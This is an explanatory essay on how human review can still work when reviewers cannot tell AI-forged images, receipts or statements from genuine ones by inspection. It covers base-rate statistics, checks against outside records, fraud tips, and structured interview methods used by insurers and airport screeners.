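# What human reviewers can still contribute when they cannot judge the work by looking at it

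## When looking at the item no longer tells a reviewer enough

In human review, a person checks something before other people rely on it. Journal referees read papers, insurers check receipts, moderators look at posts, programmers read one another's code, and staff at AI companies examine what their models produce. The thing under review, which could also be a photo, a dataset or a proof, is called an *artifact*. *Direct inspection* means judging an artifact by examining it alone, without asking where it came from or who made it. This works only if bad artifacts look different from good ones.

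Reviewers can no longer judge some scientific images by looking at them. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 52 genuine images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, which use dark bands to show how much of a protein a sample contains, and the rest showed tumours growing under the skin of laboratory animals. The team gave the images to OpenAI's image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, and asked in ordinary language for a different result, for instance by keeping the background and reversing the protein trend. After an average of five to ten attempts per image, they had 52 forgeries, each indicating a different finding from its original. All 104 images were judged by 24 PhD-level researchers, who were active peer reviewers with more than five years' experience.

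Their mean accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as random guessing. They flagged 38.5% of the bad items, a rate called *sensitivity*, and passed 61.5% of the good items, a rate called *specificity*.

The team also ran three commercial AI detectors, each of which gives an image a score. Detector performance is usually summarized by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The best detector, AI or Not, reached 0.790 (95% confidence interval 0.695 to 0.885), followed by Is It AI at 0.733 and Illuminarty at 0.485. At 0.790, the genuine image still gets the higher score in about one pair out of five, and the team saw no cut-off that a journal could safely use routinely.

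The study's figures apply only to forgeries that came out well, because the team discarded the failures. They don't show how often an attempt succeeds. A real forger would also discard failures, so the selection is less artificial than it sounds. The reviewers had no forensic training or practice round because the team wanted to imitate ordinary peer review. Trained image analysts might do better. The sample included only two kinds of image from 16 studies, which is weak evidence for conclusions about biomedical images in general.

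### What a flag is worth

The figure 38.5% comes up twice in these results. The reviewers flagged 38.5% of the forgeries, and since they passed 61.5% of the genuine images, they flagged 38.5% of those as well. (With equal numbers of each, the two rates average to 50.0% and not the published 50.5%, but the half point makes no difference here.)

Call the *base rate*, the share of bad items among all items before any check, p. With sensitivity s and specificity c, the probability that a flagged image is a forgery is

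$$P(\text{forgery} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The numerator covers the forgeries that reviewers flag, and the denominator adds the genuine images that they flag by mistake. When s equals 1 − c, as it does here, the expression reduces to p, so a flag from these reviewers does not change the probability that an image is forged.

In the experiment, p was one half, but it is presumably far lower among the images that reach a journal. When the base rate is low, even a good check can flag more genuine images than forgeries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal receives 4,000 images, of which 200 (5%) are forgeries, and has a check with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The check flags 160 forgeries and 190 genuine images, so a flagged image has a 46% chance of being a forgery. The check is still very useful, because that chance is about nine times the base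 rate, while an image that passes has only about a 1% chance of being a forgery.

Real checks tend to do worse. In *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, Gosselin (2025) tested three free detectors on 48 AI-made blots and 48 genuine ones from 2015. The most sensitive, Is It AI?, flagged 96% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine blots. He calculated that if one blot in 200 were fake, only about 1% of its flags would be correct. Its sensitivity fell to 58% when he merely cropped the images from four lanes to two. Radiologists' flags on chest X-rays were more informative. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, radiologists flagged only 45.0% of the synthetic images, but they also flagged only 7.6% of the real ones.

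Here is what each check would do with the invented pile of 4,000 images, assuming its measured rates carried over:

| Check | Forgeries flagged, of 200 | Genuine images flagged, of 3,800 | Chance that a flagged image is forged | Chance that a passed image is forged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers in Luo and colleagues | 77 | 1,463 | 5% | 5% |
| Is It AI? in Gosselin, four-lane blots | 192 | 1,742 | 10% | 0.4% |
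| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 90 | 289 | 24% | 3% |
| Invented useful check | 160 | 190 | 46% | 1% |

In every row, most of the flagged images are genuine. At base rates like these, a flag justifies further checking but seldom rejection.

### Four ways inspection fails

AI-generated video, like the fake blots, can look real. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, silent five-second clips of a single person speaking. The volunteers correctly labelled 52.6% of the AI-generated clips and 76.0% of the real ones. Their accuracy on AI-generated clips varied widely by generator. They caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but when the generator LTX 2.3 animated the opening frame of a real video, they called the result fake 25.2% of the time, about as often as they called real footage fake (24.0%), so looking did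 not help them tell the two apart.

Scores like these depend heavily on which fakes the experimenter picks. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult cases, and its 165 participants averaged 54%. By contrast, 1,667 adults got 85% right on face portraits from mid-2025 generators, in data that *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later used as a human baseline. Direct inspection therefore still works in some cases, but a reviewer may not notice when it fails. *Confidence without consensus?* asked reviewers to tell AI-written urology abstracts from human ones, and neither their confidence nor their agreement with each other was a sign that they were right.

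**The content is hidden.** With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so a moderator at the messaging company can't read it. Omissions are a milder version of this problem. A clinical note that leaves out a drug allergy can look just like the note of a patient who has none.

**The work is too complex.** On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge published no readable paper alongside it. He put the written version at 60,000 pages. No referee could read the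 whole proof, even though every line is open to inspection.

**There is too much work to review.** In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) uses the strong term "industrial pollution" for this, arguing that mathematicians absorb results by reading and criticising them, and have limited attention for doing so. Programmers face the same problem daily. According to *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), a newsletter from a company that sells developer-productivity tools, the amount of code per change at Meta rose 106% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose 51%, while the share of changes that colleagues reviewed within 24 hours fell. If those two increases simply multiply, each developer now produces about three times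 as much code to review.

When there is a lot of work to review, reviewers have to weigh the time checking takes against the time missed errors waste. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a worked example in which an AI reviewer checks figures in a financial draft. Each look-up takes 3 minutes, a full check takes 27 minutes, and a missed error uses up 10 hours, or 600 minutes. A full check therefore saves time only when more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error. One look-up caught 32% of the planted errors, three caught 48%, and nine caught all of them.

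### What else a reviewer can do

*Context-gathering* means looking outside the artifact for information that bears on whether it is true, genuine or acceptable, for example with a reverse image search. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) studied a Reddit forum whose members debate whether pictures and videos are real. Only 3.9% of the comments that gave reasons cited an outside source, but 20.6% of the forum's automatic discussion summaries did, which suggests that one person who finds the original can settle a whole thread. Elmas regards tracing the source as among the most reliable methods. This is plausible, but the data show only how often people used the method and which verdict they reached, not how often that verdict was right.

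An *interview* means questioning the person or AI system behind an artifact and testing the answers. It assumes that whoever submitted the work knows something about it. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and found that this assumption holds less often than it used to. Among those who answered the question, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. One reviewer described asking an author why they had done something and being told that the AI did it and the author left it that way.

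A *process check* examines how an artifact was made, through records, logs, site visits or controls. Luo and colleagues, who haven't tested their proposals, want journals to demand uncropped original images and screen the files' metadata, much as some medical editors ask for raw trial data. They also want referees to look for biological implausibilities, which is still direct inspection, but better informed.

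A *specification check* means confirming that the task, assumptions or formal statement match what people wanted. This can matter when nobody can read the work, as with the Riemann proof. Software confirmed that the proof was valid, but could not alone establish that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, relies for that on a formal statement that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted. Programmers also seem to be paying more attention to whether work matches what people wanted. Of the 322 developers whom Newman and colleagues asked, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, and 56% said they now put more effort into checking that a change addresses the right problem.

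### What counts as evidence that a role works

Surveys like that one show what reviewers do and how they feel about it, but they can't establish that the software got better or that a particular role measurably improves outcomes. In the same survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but developers who used AI for reviewing found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

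A trial needs a comparison group, meaning similar reviewers or cases without whatever is being tested. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked the paperwork behind court judgments against defendants who had not responded, some of it with an AI assistant and some without. Compared with the unassisted reviews, the assistant raised accuracy by 6.0% and cut reviewing time by over 25%.

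Researchers running the study also need to know the right answers. Sometimes these emerge later, but often the practical way to have them is a *seeded test*, in which researchers plant known faults or known liars among ordinary items. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes one by Biro and colleagues. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and checked whether the physicians removed the errors before sending the replies. The medical reference service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, which an ordinary clinic could go months without discovering.

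False alarms have to count too, or a reviewer who flags everything gets a perfect score. On 285 posts with known answers, the Reddit forum caught 80% of the AI-made items, but it also condemned 55 of the 166 real ones. If 5% of items were AI-made, its verdict of "AI" would be right about 11% of the time. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people caught about 80% of the false matches that a face recognition algorithm made at its strictest setting. Their ability to tell false matches from true ones was a d′ of about 1. Under the standard model for that statistic, catching 80% of false matches at that level of ability implies wrongly rejecting about four in ten correct ones. Stricter settings also left fewer errors, but those were harder for people to catch, so a reviewer's score on easy items is a poor guide to how well they will judge the items that get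 past a good algorithm.

Finally, a suspicion only helps if it leads to less harm. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in the main US food-aid programme, models flagging and correction separately. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors among those flags, so 64% of the detectable errors are removed. When reviewers rely on the AI's flags alone, making either detection or correction perfect brings 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate. These are modelled numbers, but they show how a study that measures only flagging can miss half of the problem.

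### Helping is different from needing a human

A role can pass all of these tests and still be done better by a machine. Kim and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same portraits that people had judged. Adults in their twenties scored 88.5%, so human inspection was useful, but OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, released in July 2026, scored 92.8%. People's one advantage was that their errors were balanced. They mistook real photos for fakes about as often as the reverse, whereas Anthropic's claude-fable-5 caught all 132 fakes but also called 22.7% of the real photos AI-made. This advantage seems a weak reason to keep a person in the job, since correcting a model's known bias should be easier than making people better at spotting fakes.

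Clinical notes may be an exception. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges have particular trouble noticing what a note leaves out, and that five kinds of remedy failed to make their detection of omissions usable. Physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment caught omissions about as often as outright errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of either, and they were reviewing patient messages, not clinical notes. To find out whether clinical notes need a human reader, researchers would have to give the same seeded notes to physicians alone, to an AI alone and to the two together.

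## Expense and workplace fraud: outside records and tips from colleagues

Employees usually get reimbursed for a client dinner by submitting a receipt. Finance staff used to treat the receipt as reasonable proof of the purchase, because a convincing fake took photo-editing skill or a paid template service. Image generators have made both unnecessary. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), a free tool can produce a receipt with realistic paper texture, accurate items and a matching timestamp in under a minute. *Faking Receipts with AI* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a Financial Times report on fakes with wrinkled paper, signatures and dishes from real menus.

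The most widely quoted numbers come from AppZen, which sells software that audits expense claims. AI-made receipts were 0% of the fraudulent documents its software flagged in March 2025 and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (Thrift, 2026) adds that AppZen counted 1,471 AI-made receipts over 12 months, submitted by 745 employees at 174 companies and claiming $148,143 in total. That is about $100 per receipt, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates, and only about $850 per company.

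### What the 70.8% measures

AppZen's figure is a share of the fakes that AppZen caught, but the PYMNTS headline presents it as a share of expense fraud. Suppose employees submitted 1,000 AI-made fakes and 1,000 template fakes, and the software caught 80% of the first kind and 33% of the second. AI-made fakes would be 70.8% of the catches but 50% of the fraud. If the software were instead worse at catching AI-made fakes than template ones, a 70.8% share of the catches would mean a true share above 70.8%.

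The starting point of 0% has a similar problem. According to The Star's *When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI* (2025), AppZen began building its tool for detecting chatbot-made receipts only after people started posting instructions for making them, so some of the rise may come from better detection. The company's figures for September 2025 also differ between sources. The Star gives about 30% of fraudulent receipts, while ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025) gives about 14% of fraudulent documents. A large shift towards AI still seems likely because the tools are free and good, but its size is uncertain.

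None of this shows how many receipts are fake. AppZen's chief technology officer told Treasury News Network, in *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, that fakes are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts. The audit tool of SAP Concur, another expense-software company, flagged as possibly AI-made about 1% of the receipts it checked. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of genuine receipts would flag that many even if none were fake.

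Fake receipts appear far more common in surveys. In Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026), a poll of 2,000 American and British workers, four in ten of the Americans admitted to making a fake receipt with AI. PYMNTS breaks this down into 19% who invented a purchase, 15% who inflated a real one and 6% who recreated a lost receipt. Emburse, like AppZen, sells expense software. Its 40% figure seems hard to reconcile with the 745 people caught at 174 companies, unless AppZen misses nearly all fake receipts or the poll overstates the problem.

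### Looking harder at the document

SAP Concur advises its customers, "Do not trust your eyes." Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at the accountancy body ICAEW, disagrees. He finds AI-made receipts fairly easy to spot and has yet to see one that would fool him. His experience is limited evidence, though, because he wouldn't know about any that had fooled him.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 lay people on photographs of the kind that turn up in civil disputes, half of them AI-generated. Participants did worst on receipts. They caught 70.9% of the synthetic receipts but also called 51.3% of the real ones synthetic. If 1% of receipts were fake, a receipt flagged by these participants would have only about a 1.4% chance of being fake. The best AI model in the study, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 90.0% of the receipts correctly, compared with 60.8%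 for people.

Checking a receipt's arithmetic works better than judging its appearance, at least for older fakes. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, gave 935 AI-made and 300 genuine receipts to five AI models and 30 human annotators. The people were better at noticing visual flaws, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were better at identifying the fakes, mainly because they checked whether the items added up to the subtotal and whether the tax matched the rate. Grok 4 caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged 90.3% of the genuine receipts. The image generator had introduced the arithmetic errors while drawing the numbers. A generator that copies figures accurately would not make these errors, so the models' advantage may not last.

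Professionals who review financial documents also seem to do better when they compare numbers than when they judge appearance. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to change the names, addresses and account numbers in genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms. Three experienced reviewers each received one applicant's package without knowing it had been altered. They raised a concern that traced back to an actual edit in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%). In all 14, the clue was a mismatched identifier, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. The reviewers also complained of odd backgrounds and cropped-looking transactions, but the genuine statements had these too.

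The reviewers noticed 9 of the 23 files with a contradiction inside the file, but only 5 of the 78 where they had to compare one file with another. Comparing files is tedious for people but easy for software. The study is small, included no genuine packages and paid reviewers $25 or $30 for reviewing more than 40 files, so it is weak evidence of what a lender's full process would catch. Several of its authors work for Scam.ai, which sells document-fraud detection. Its more general lesson is still sound. Consistency checks catch careless forgers, but because every document in the package came from the applicant, a forger who uses the same false account number throughout will pass them.

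### Checking a claim without trusting its image

A reviewer therefore needs records that the claimant did not supply. For example, an employee whose company automatically approves anything under $50 might invent a claim for a $48 dinner in Denver.

The first place to look is the company's card records. Software can search them for a $48 payment that evening and check the merchant category code, which identifies the type of business. A $28 payment would suggest that the employee inflated the bill. If there is no payment, the employee may have invented the dinner or paid in cash. A company can avoid most of this ambiguity by requiring staff to put work purchases on a company card, which makes the receipt much less important.

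If the card records don't settle it, the restaurant's own records might. ICAEW reports that many companies are piloting digital receipts that merchants send directly to the employer, which would automate this check too. Without such a receipt, a person has to contact the restaurant, using contact details that don't come from the claimant's receipt. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that a language model can invent a "ghost vendor" with a long paper trail, so a supplier's website and invoices may be as false as the claim.

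A reviewer can next compare the claim with the employee's itinerary. AppZen once caught an employee who had submitted AI-made receipts for flights and hotels in Bangkok, a city the employee had not visited. Software can compare a claim with booked travel, but a person may have to read a diary or ask a manager to find out whether a meeting took place. This check works better for rejecting claims than for confirming them, because an employee who was in the right city may still not have bought the dinner they claimed.

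Software can also compare the claim with every other claim, including those of colleagues at the same meal, much more easily than a clerk can. It can find the same bill submitted twice, or restaurant receipts from different nights that name the same server. AppZen described one employee who submitted 45 fake receipts averaging just under $50, each of which would have looked unremarkable on its own.

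The last step, asking the employee, needs a person. An article in Accounting Today attributes the vast majority of incorrect expense reports to error, and AppZen's chief executive says that an employee's first fake receipt often replaces a lost one for a real expense. A mismatch in the records doesn't show whether the employee lost a receipt or invented a dinner, but a short conversation might. Insurers and airport screeners have developed structured ways to hold such conversations.

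It matters that software screens receipts before people do, because the sums are small. If one receipt in 1,000 were a $100 fake, checking every receipt by hand could save at most 10 cents per receipt. If software first narrowed the pile until one in five was fake, each human check could save up to $20. The evidence for matching receipts to outside records is mostly this kind of reasoning, plus a few anecdotes from vendors. The reasoning is persuasive because someone who forges a receipt can't easily add a matching payment to the bank's records. But AppZen's published counts leave out false alarms and missed fakes, so we can't tell from them how much fraud the method prevents or how many honest employees it delays.

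### How workplace fraud comes to light

Larger frauds often come to light when someone who knows about them speaks up. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about frauds people committed against their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips first exposed 43% of them, internal audit 15%, management review 13%, document examination 5%, automated monitoring of transactions or data 3%, and external audit 2%.

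Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. These people often know things that no document contains, for example that a supplier never delivered or that a manager's brother owns the company sending the invoices. Messaging companies depend on users' reports of abuse for a similar reason.

The low figure for document examination stands out because fraudsters created false physical documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. But the detection figures are shares of all discoveries, so they are a poor guide to how good each method is. A method can have a low share because few organisations use it or because a tip usually arrives first. The figure for external audit is more informative, since 83% of the organisations had their financial statements audited and the auditors still made only 2% of the discoveries. However, auditors mostly look for errors large enough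 to mislead investors, and the median loss here was only $104,000.

A tip also makes later inspection more useful, because the reviewer knows where to look. In the earlier example of a journal's image check, only 46% of flags were right, because few of the images were forged. If a credible tip leads the reviewer to a supplier with half its invoices false, 94% of flags from an equally good check would be right.

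The 43% should not be applied to fake dinner receipts, because ACFE asked each examiner for the largest case they had investigated and counted only completed investigations with a reasonably certain culprit. Expense schemes appeared in 13% of the cases, with a median loss of $36,000 and a median duration of 18 months. A colleague might notice a scheme of that size and length, but probably not a single invented $48 dinner.

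### Do hotlines reduce losses?

ACFE also compared organisations that had various controls with organisations that did not:

| Control | Organisations with it | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Median duration with and without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline | 73% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 and 17 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 and 12 months |
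| External audit of financial statements | 83% | $100,000 | $150,000 | 12 and 15 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 months |

Organisations with a hotline had median losses one-third lower, but this is weak evidence that hotlines reduce losses, because all 18 controls that ACFE studied went with lower median losses. External audits found only 2% of the frauds but went with the same difference, and codes of conduct, which cannot detect fraud themselves, went with a larger one. Audits and codes may deter some people, but a likelier explanation for much of the pattern is that well-run organisations have most of these controls and would lose less anyway.

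Organisation size explains part of this gap. Hotlines existed at 85% of organisations with at least 100 employees and at 24% of smaller ones, which were also less likely to have each of the other controls. Size probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the median loss at the smaller organisations was $126,000, not far above the $100,000 to $123,000 at larger ones.

Counting only detected frauds can also make the median loss misleading. A hotline that uncovers many small frauds will lower the median among known cases, even if it saves no money. A hotline that works as intended could also raise the median by exposing a large, old fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

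Fraud-awareness training may lead employees to report more fraud, but ACFE's figures are weak evidence for it. ACFE says that trained employees were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, since 71% of employee whistleblowers had such training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organisations trained their employees. Dividing 71 by 67 and 29 by 33 to account for this reduces the ratio to about 1.2.

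A better test would introduce hotlines or rewards at randomly chosen branches of the same company, then audit all the branches equally thoroughly to count the frauds nobody reported as well. It would also have to record tips that turned out to be wrong. ACFE's survey leaves these out because it includes only cases with a culprit, so it can't show how many innocent people were investigated for each fraud that a tip exposed.

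## Insurance claims and airport screening: structured interviews

When a card record or a colleague's tip casts doubt on a claim, the next step is often to ask the claimant. Sometimes the claimant's answers are the only evidence, as when a policyholder reports a stolen laptop and no record shows whether the theft happened. Asking helps only if liars answer differently from honest people, and in an ordinary conversation the difference is usually too small to notice.

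### Ordinary questions reveal little

In a field study at a large multinational company that detects insurance fraud, telephone operators interviewed 40 mock claimants, 19 honest and 21 lying. The operators classified 50% correctly, no better than chance, though with so few claimants their true accuracy could have been as high as about 65%. They had little evidence to judge by, because the claimants said little and the false statements were about as good and as plausible as the true ones.

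Watching a speaker is even less useful for detecting lies than listening. Vrij, Leal and Fisher (2018), in *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool*, cite a meta-analysis in which observers spotted lies with 52% accuracy when they could only see the person and 63% when they could only hear them. Their explanation is that liars and honest people both try to look calm, but they talk differently. Honest people tend to tell everything, while liars keep the story simple and leave out anything incriminating.

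An interviewer can also waste a promising question by suggesting the answer. Ormerod and Dando's (2015) slides, *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, describe an airport agent who stopped a young man because he thought the man might be Korean. The passenger, who was Chinese, said his father was paying for his business degree. When the agent asked what his father did, the passenger said something about moving goods around. The agent suggested "import and export", and the passenger agreed. The agent never tested any part of the story.

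### Showing claimants how much detail to give

People seldom volunteer everything they remember. A colleague who asks about your weekend expects a sentence or two, and a claimant on the phone doesn't know how much more an insurer wants. Interviewers can show claimants how much detail to give with a *model statement*, an example of a very detailed account of something unrelated, which they hear before giving their own account or between a first and a second telling. Vrij and his co-authors use a 734-word recording of a young man describing a day at a motor race. The topic is unusual so that liars can't borrow from it, and the account sounds natural because the man really was there.

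Suppose a claimant says someone took her laptop from a café on Saturday. The interviewer plays the recording and asks her to tell the story again in that much detail. If she is honest, she might now add that she had planned to work in the library but found it closed, and that she had to wait for a table. Vrij and colleagues call these details *complications*, meaning events that made things harder than they needed to be. Honest people often leave them out at first because the story makes sense without them, while liars tend to avoid them because they make the story harder to manage. The researchers recommend counting only the complications added in the second telling, because some people talk more than others.

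In the first published deception experiment with a model statement, 43 people heard one and 40 did not. Those who heard it gave longer accounts, and honest people sounded more plausible than liars only in that group. However, honest people and liars added about the same amount of detail, and Vrij and colleagues report that six of the next seven studies found the same. A model statement therefore won't help an interviewer who takes a long answer as a sign of honesty.

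### Asking for details that someone could check

The *verifiability approach* uses a dilemma that liars face. They want to give plenty of detail, because detailed stories are more believable, but any detail that an investigator can check may expose them. Their easiest solution is to give many details that nobody can check. The interviewer therefore tells claimants that liars avoid checkable details, and that an analyst will count those in their statement. A detail is checkable if it describes something that the claimant did with an identifiable person, that such a person saw, that a security camera may have captured, or that left a record, such as a phone call or card payment.

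In the café example, an honest claimant might say that she told the manager, Priya, and then rang her bank from Priya's office. A liar might say that the café was crowded, that the bag was leaning against her left foot and that she felt sick when she looked down. The second answer is just as vivid, but the insurer can't check any of it.

Harvey, Vrij and colleagues combined the two methods in *Insurance Based Lie Detection*. They recruited 80 people at a university. The 40 honest claimants had lost an item worth £100 to £1,000, or had one damaged or stolen, in the previous three years. The 40 liars had not, and made up a claim. Everyone typed a statement after reading the instructions about checkable details. Half of each group, chosen at random, also read a 377-word model statement full of such details.

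| | Honest, instructions only | Lying, instructions only | Honest, with model statement | Lying, with model statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable details, on average | 23.0 | 14.3 | 50.4 | 11.1 |
| Uncheckable details, on average | 25.5 | 55.5 | 32.8 | 102.2 |
| Average share of details that were checkable | 36% | 19% | 52% | 7% |
| Correctly classified by that share | 52.6% | 76.2% | 81.0% | 100% |

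Overall, 65% of claimants were classified correctly by their share of checkable details with the instructions alone, and 90% with the model statement added. These percentages fit groups of 19 and 21, although the paper describes four groups of 20. The model statement led honest claimants to give more checkable details and liars to give more details that could not be checked.

The 90% is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy an insurer would get, because the researchers fitted their rule to these 40 statements and did not report testing it on new ones. The benefit of the model statement also looks much larger on the measure the researchers chose to emphasise, the share of checkable details, where it raised the AUC from 0.648 to 0.911. Simply counting uncheckable details separated liars from honest people very well without a model statement, with an AUC of 0.904, and the model statement raised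 this only to 0.962.

The rule also misclassifies honest claimants. If 5% of claims were false and the same rates held, the rule would flag all 50 false claims in every 1,000, along with about 180 honest ones. Only about 22% of flagged claimants would be lying, which is enough to justify a few phone calls but not to refuse payment.

Many dishonest claimants don't invent the whole event. Someone whose laptop was stolen but who claims it was a more expensive model can name the café manager and give the time of the call to the police. Such a claimant would do well on this test because almost everything in the statement is true. An insurer would need the original purchase record to catch the exaggeration.

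The researchers counted the checkable details but did not check any of them. An insurer could check them, for example by ringing Priya. I think the best reason to use the verifiability approach is that its questions produce leads, even if the count turns out to be a poor way to detect lies.

### Smaller effects on a second look

A direct replication of an early verifiability experiment gives good reason to doubt the value of counting checkable details. In it, 72 people wrote statements saying they had done routine activities on campus, but the liars had stolen an exam instead. Honest people again gave more checkable details, but the difference was 0.49 times the typical spread between people (Cohen's *d*), compared with 1.14 in the original. If the counts followed a bell curve with equal spread in both groups, the best cut-off would classify about 60% of people correctly at 0.49 and about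 72% at 1.14. Counting all details, checkable or not, worked better, with a *d* of 0.80, or about 66% correct. The replication supports the theory that liars hold back checkable details, but it gives interviewers little reason to count those details separately.

The model statement has had more mixed results. Porter, Taylor and Salvanelli (2020) argue in *A critical analysis of the Model Statement literature* that it isn't ready for practical use. They judge that it did not help to detect lies in seven of the 14 experiments they list. In one of the seven, it helped the liars, who added about as many checkable details as the honest participants did. The experiments also used different example statements and measured different things, so it is hard to say what a successful result confirms. These critics had reason to want the model statement to work. Porter works at Portsmouth, the university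 where Vrij's group developed much of the method, and one of the 14 experiments, by Porter and Salvanelli, found that it did help.

Vrij and colleagues say that most of the research comes from Vrij's laboratory and that other groups should repeat it. They also say that police and intelligence officers have already started using the technique. Their preferred measure, complications, is a further problem because someone has to decide what counts as one. *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025), a review that takes complications as its example, warns that flexibility in coding statements can produce false positives, meaning apparent cues to lying that arose by chance.

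### Testing accounts at the airport

Airport interviewers face a harder version of the problem because very few passengers are lying and each interview lasts only a few minutes. The United States requires its airlines to interview passengers flying there from other countries. Under the usual method, agents ask everyone the same questions and look for "suspicious signs" such as sweating, agitation or unsuitable clothes. Dando and Ormerod (2020) observed in *Aviation security by consent using the Controlled Cognitive Engagement (CCE) alternative screening* that frequent flyers sometimes answer before the agent has finished the question. According to the University of Sussex, where Ormerod works, he thinks the method survives because it is cheap to teach and fits folk beliefs about lying.

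Ormerod and Dando designed a replacement called Controlled Cognitive Engagement. The agent begins with friendly conversation, which shows how the passenger talks when relaxed. The agent then asks open questions that commit the passenger to an account, followed by a question the passenger wouldn't expect but should be able to answer if the account is true. The agent goes through this cycle three times, on different topics, and then decides whether to send the passenger for further screening.

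Bower's *Right questions could help spot devious air passengers* gives the example of a passenger who mentions having studied at Oxford. A little later, the agent asks how students get from the railway station to the university. A real graduate will probably find this easy and may add a complaint about the bus. Someone with an invented past realises that they ought to know and becomes vague. Agents look for that change, and an algorithm helps them vary the questions from one passenger to the next.

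*Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015) reports a randomised trial of the method. By Bower's account, the trial included 162 agents at seven major European airports. The researchers assigned 79 of them to a week in the classroom and a week of training on the job, and all but two passed the training. The other 83 carried on with the standard interview. Both kinds of interview took about three minutes.

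Over eight months, the researchers sent 204 mock passengers through security, about one for every 1,000 genuine passengers. The agents didn't know which passengers were mock. Dando, the co-designer, explains in *A new way to spot danger at airports* (2014) that each had a valid ticket, an entry in the airline's database and a week to learn a false cover story. They brought their own passports and suitcases. They received £60 for taking part and another £60 if they got through.

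Agents who tested passengers' accounts caught 66% of the mock passengers. Agents who watched for suspicious signs caught under 5%, or ten people. The first group also improved with practice, from 60% in the first month to 72% in the sixth, while the second fell from 6% to zero. Reports of the trial differ on some details. For example, Dando gives a 3% detection rate for watching for suspicious signs and puts the number of trained officers at 97. Every version shows a large gap between the two methods.

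### False alarms and honest passengers

The agents didn't catch more liars by suspecting everyone. Bower reports that they flagged a fraction of 1% of genuine passengers, both in the six months before the trial and during it, whichever method they used. Nobody knows how many of those passengers were in fact lying. The exact fraction matters because genuine passengers were so numerous. Here is what a flag would be worth at three possible rates, with 100 mock passengers among 100,000 genuine ones:

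| Genuine passengers flagged | Number flagged by mistake | Chance that a flagged passenger is a mock passenger, testing accounts | Same chance, watching for suspicious signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 100 | 40% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 12% | 1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 6% | 0.5% |

(The last column assumes that agents catch 5%.) Testing accounts makes a flag far more informative at any of these rates, but most flags are still wrong. This is tolerable at an airport because a flag leads to a closer search, not an arrest. Real attackers are also much rarer than one in 1,000. If one passenger in ten million were an attacker and agents wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, only about one flagged passenger in 15,000 would be an attacker. The interview can help agents decide whom to search, but it can't identify a terrorist by itself.

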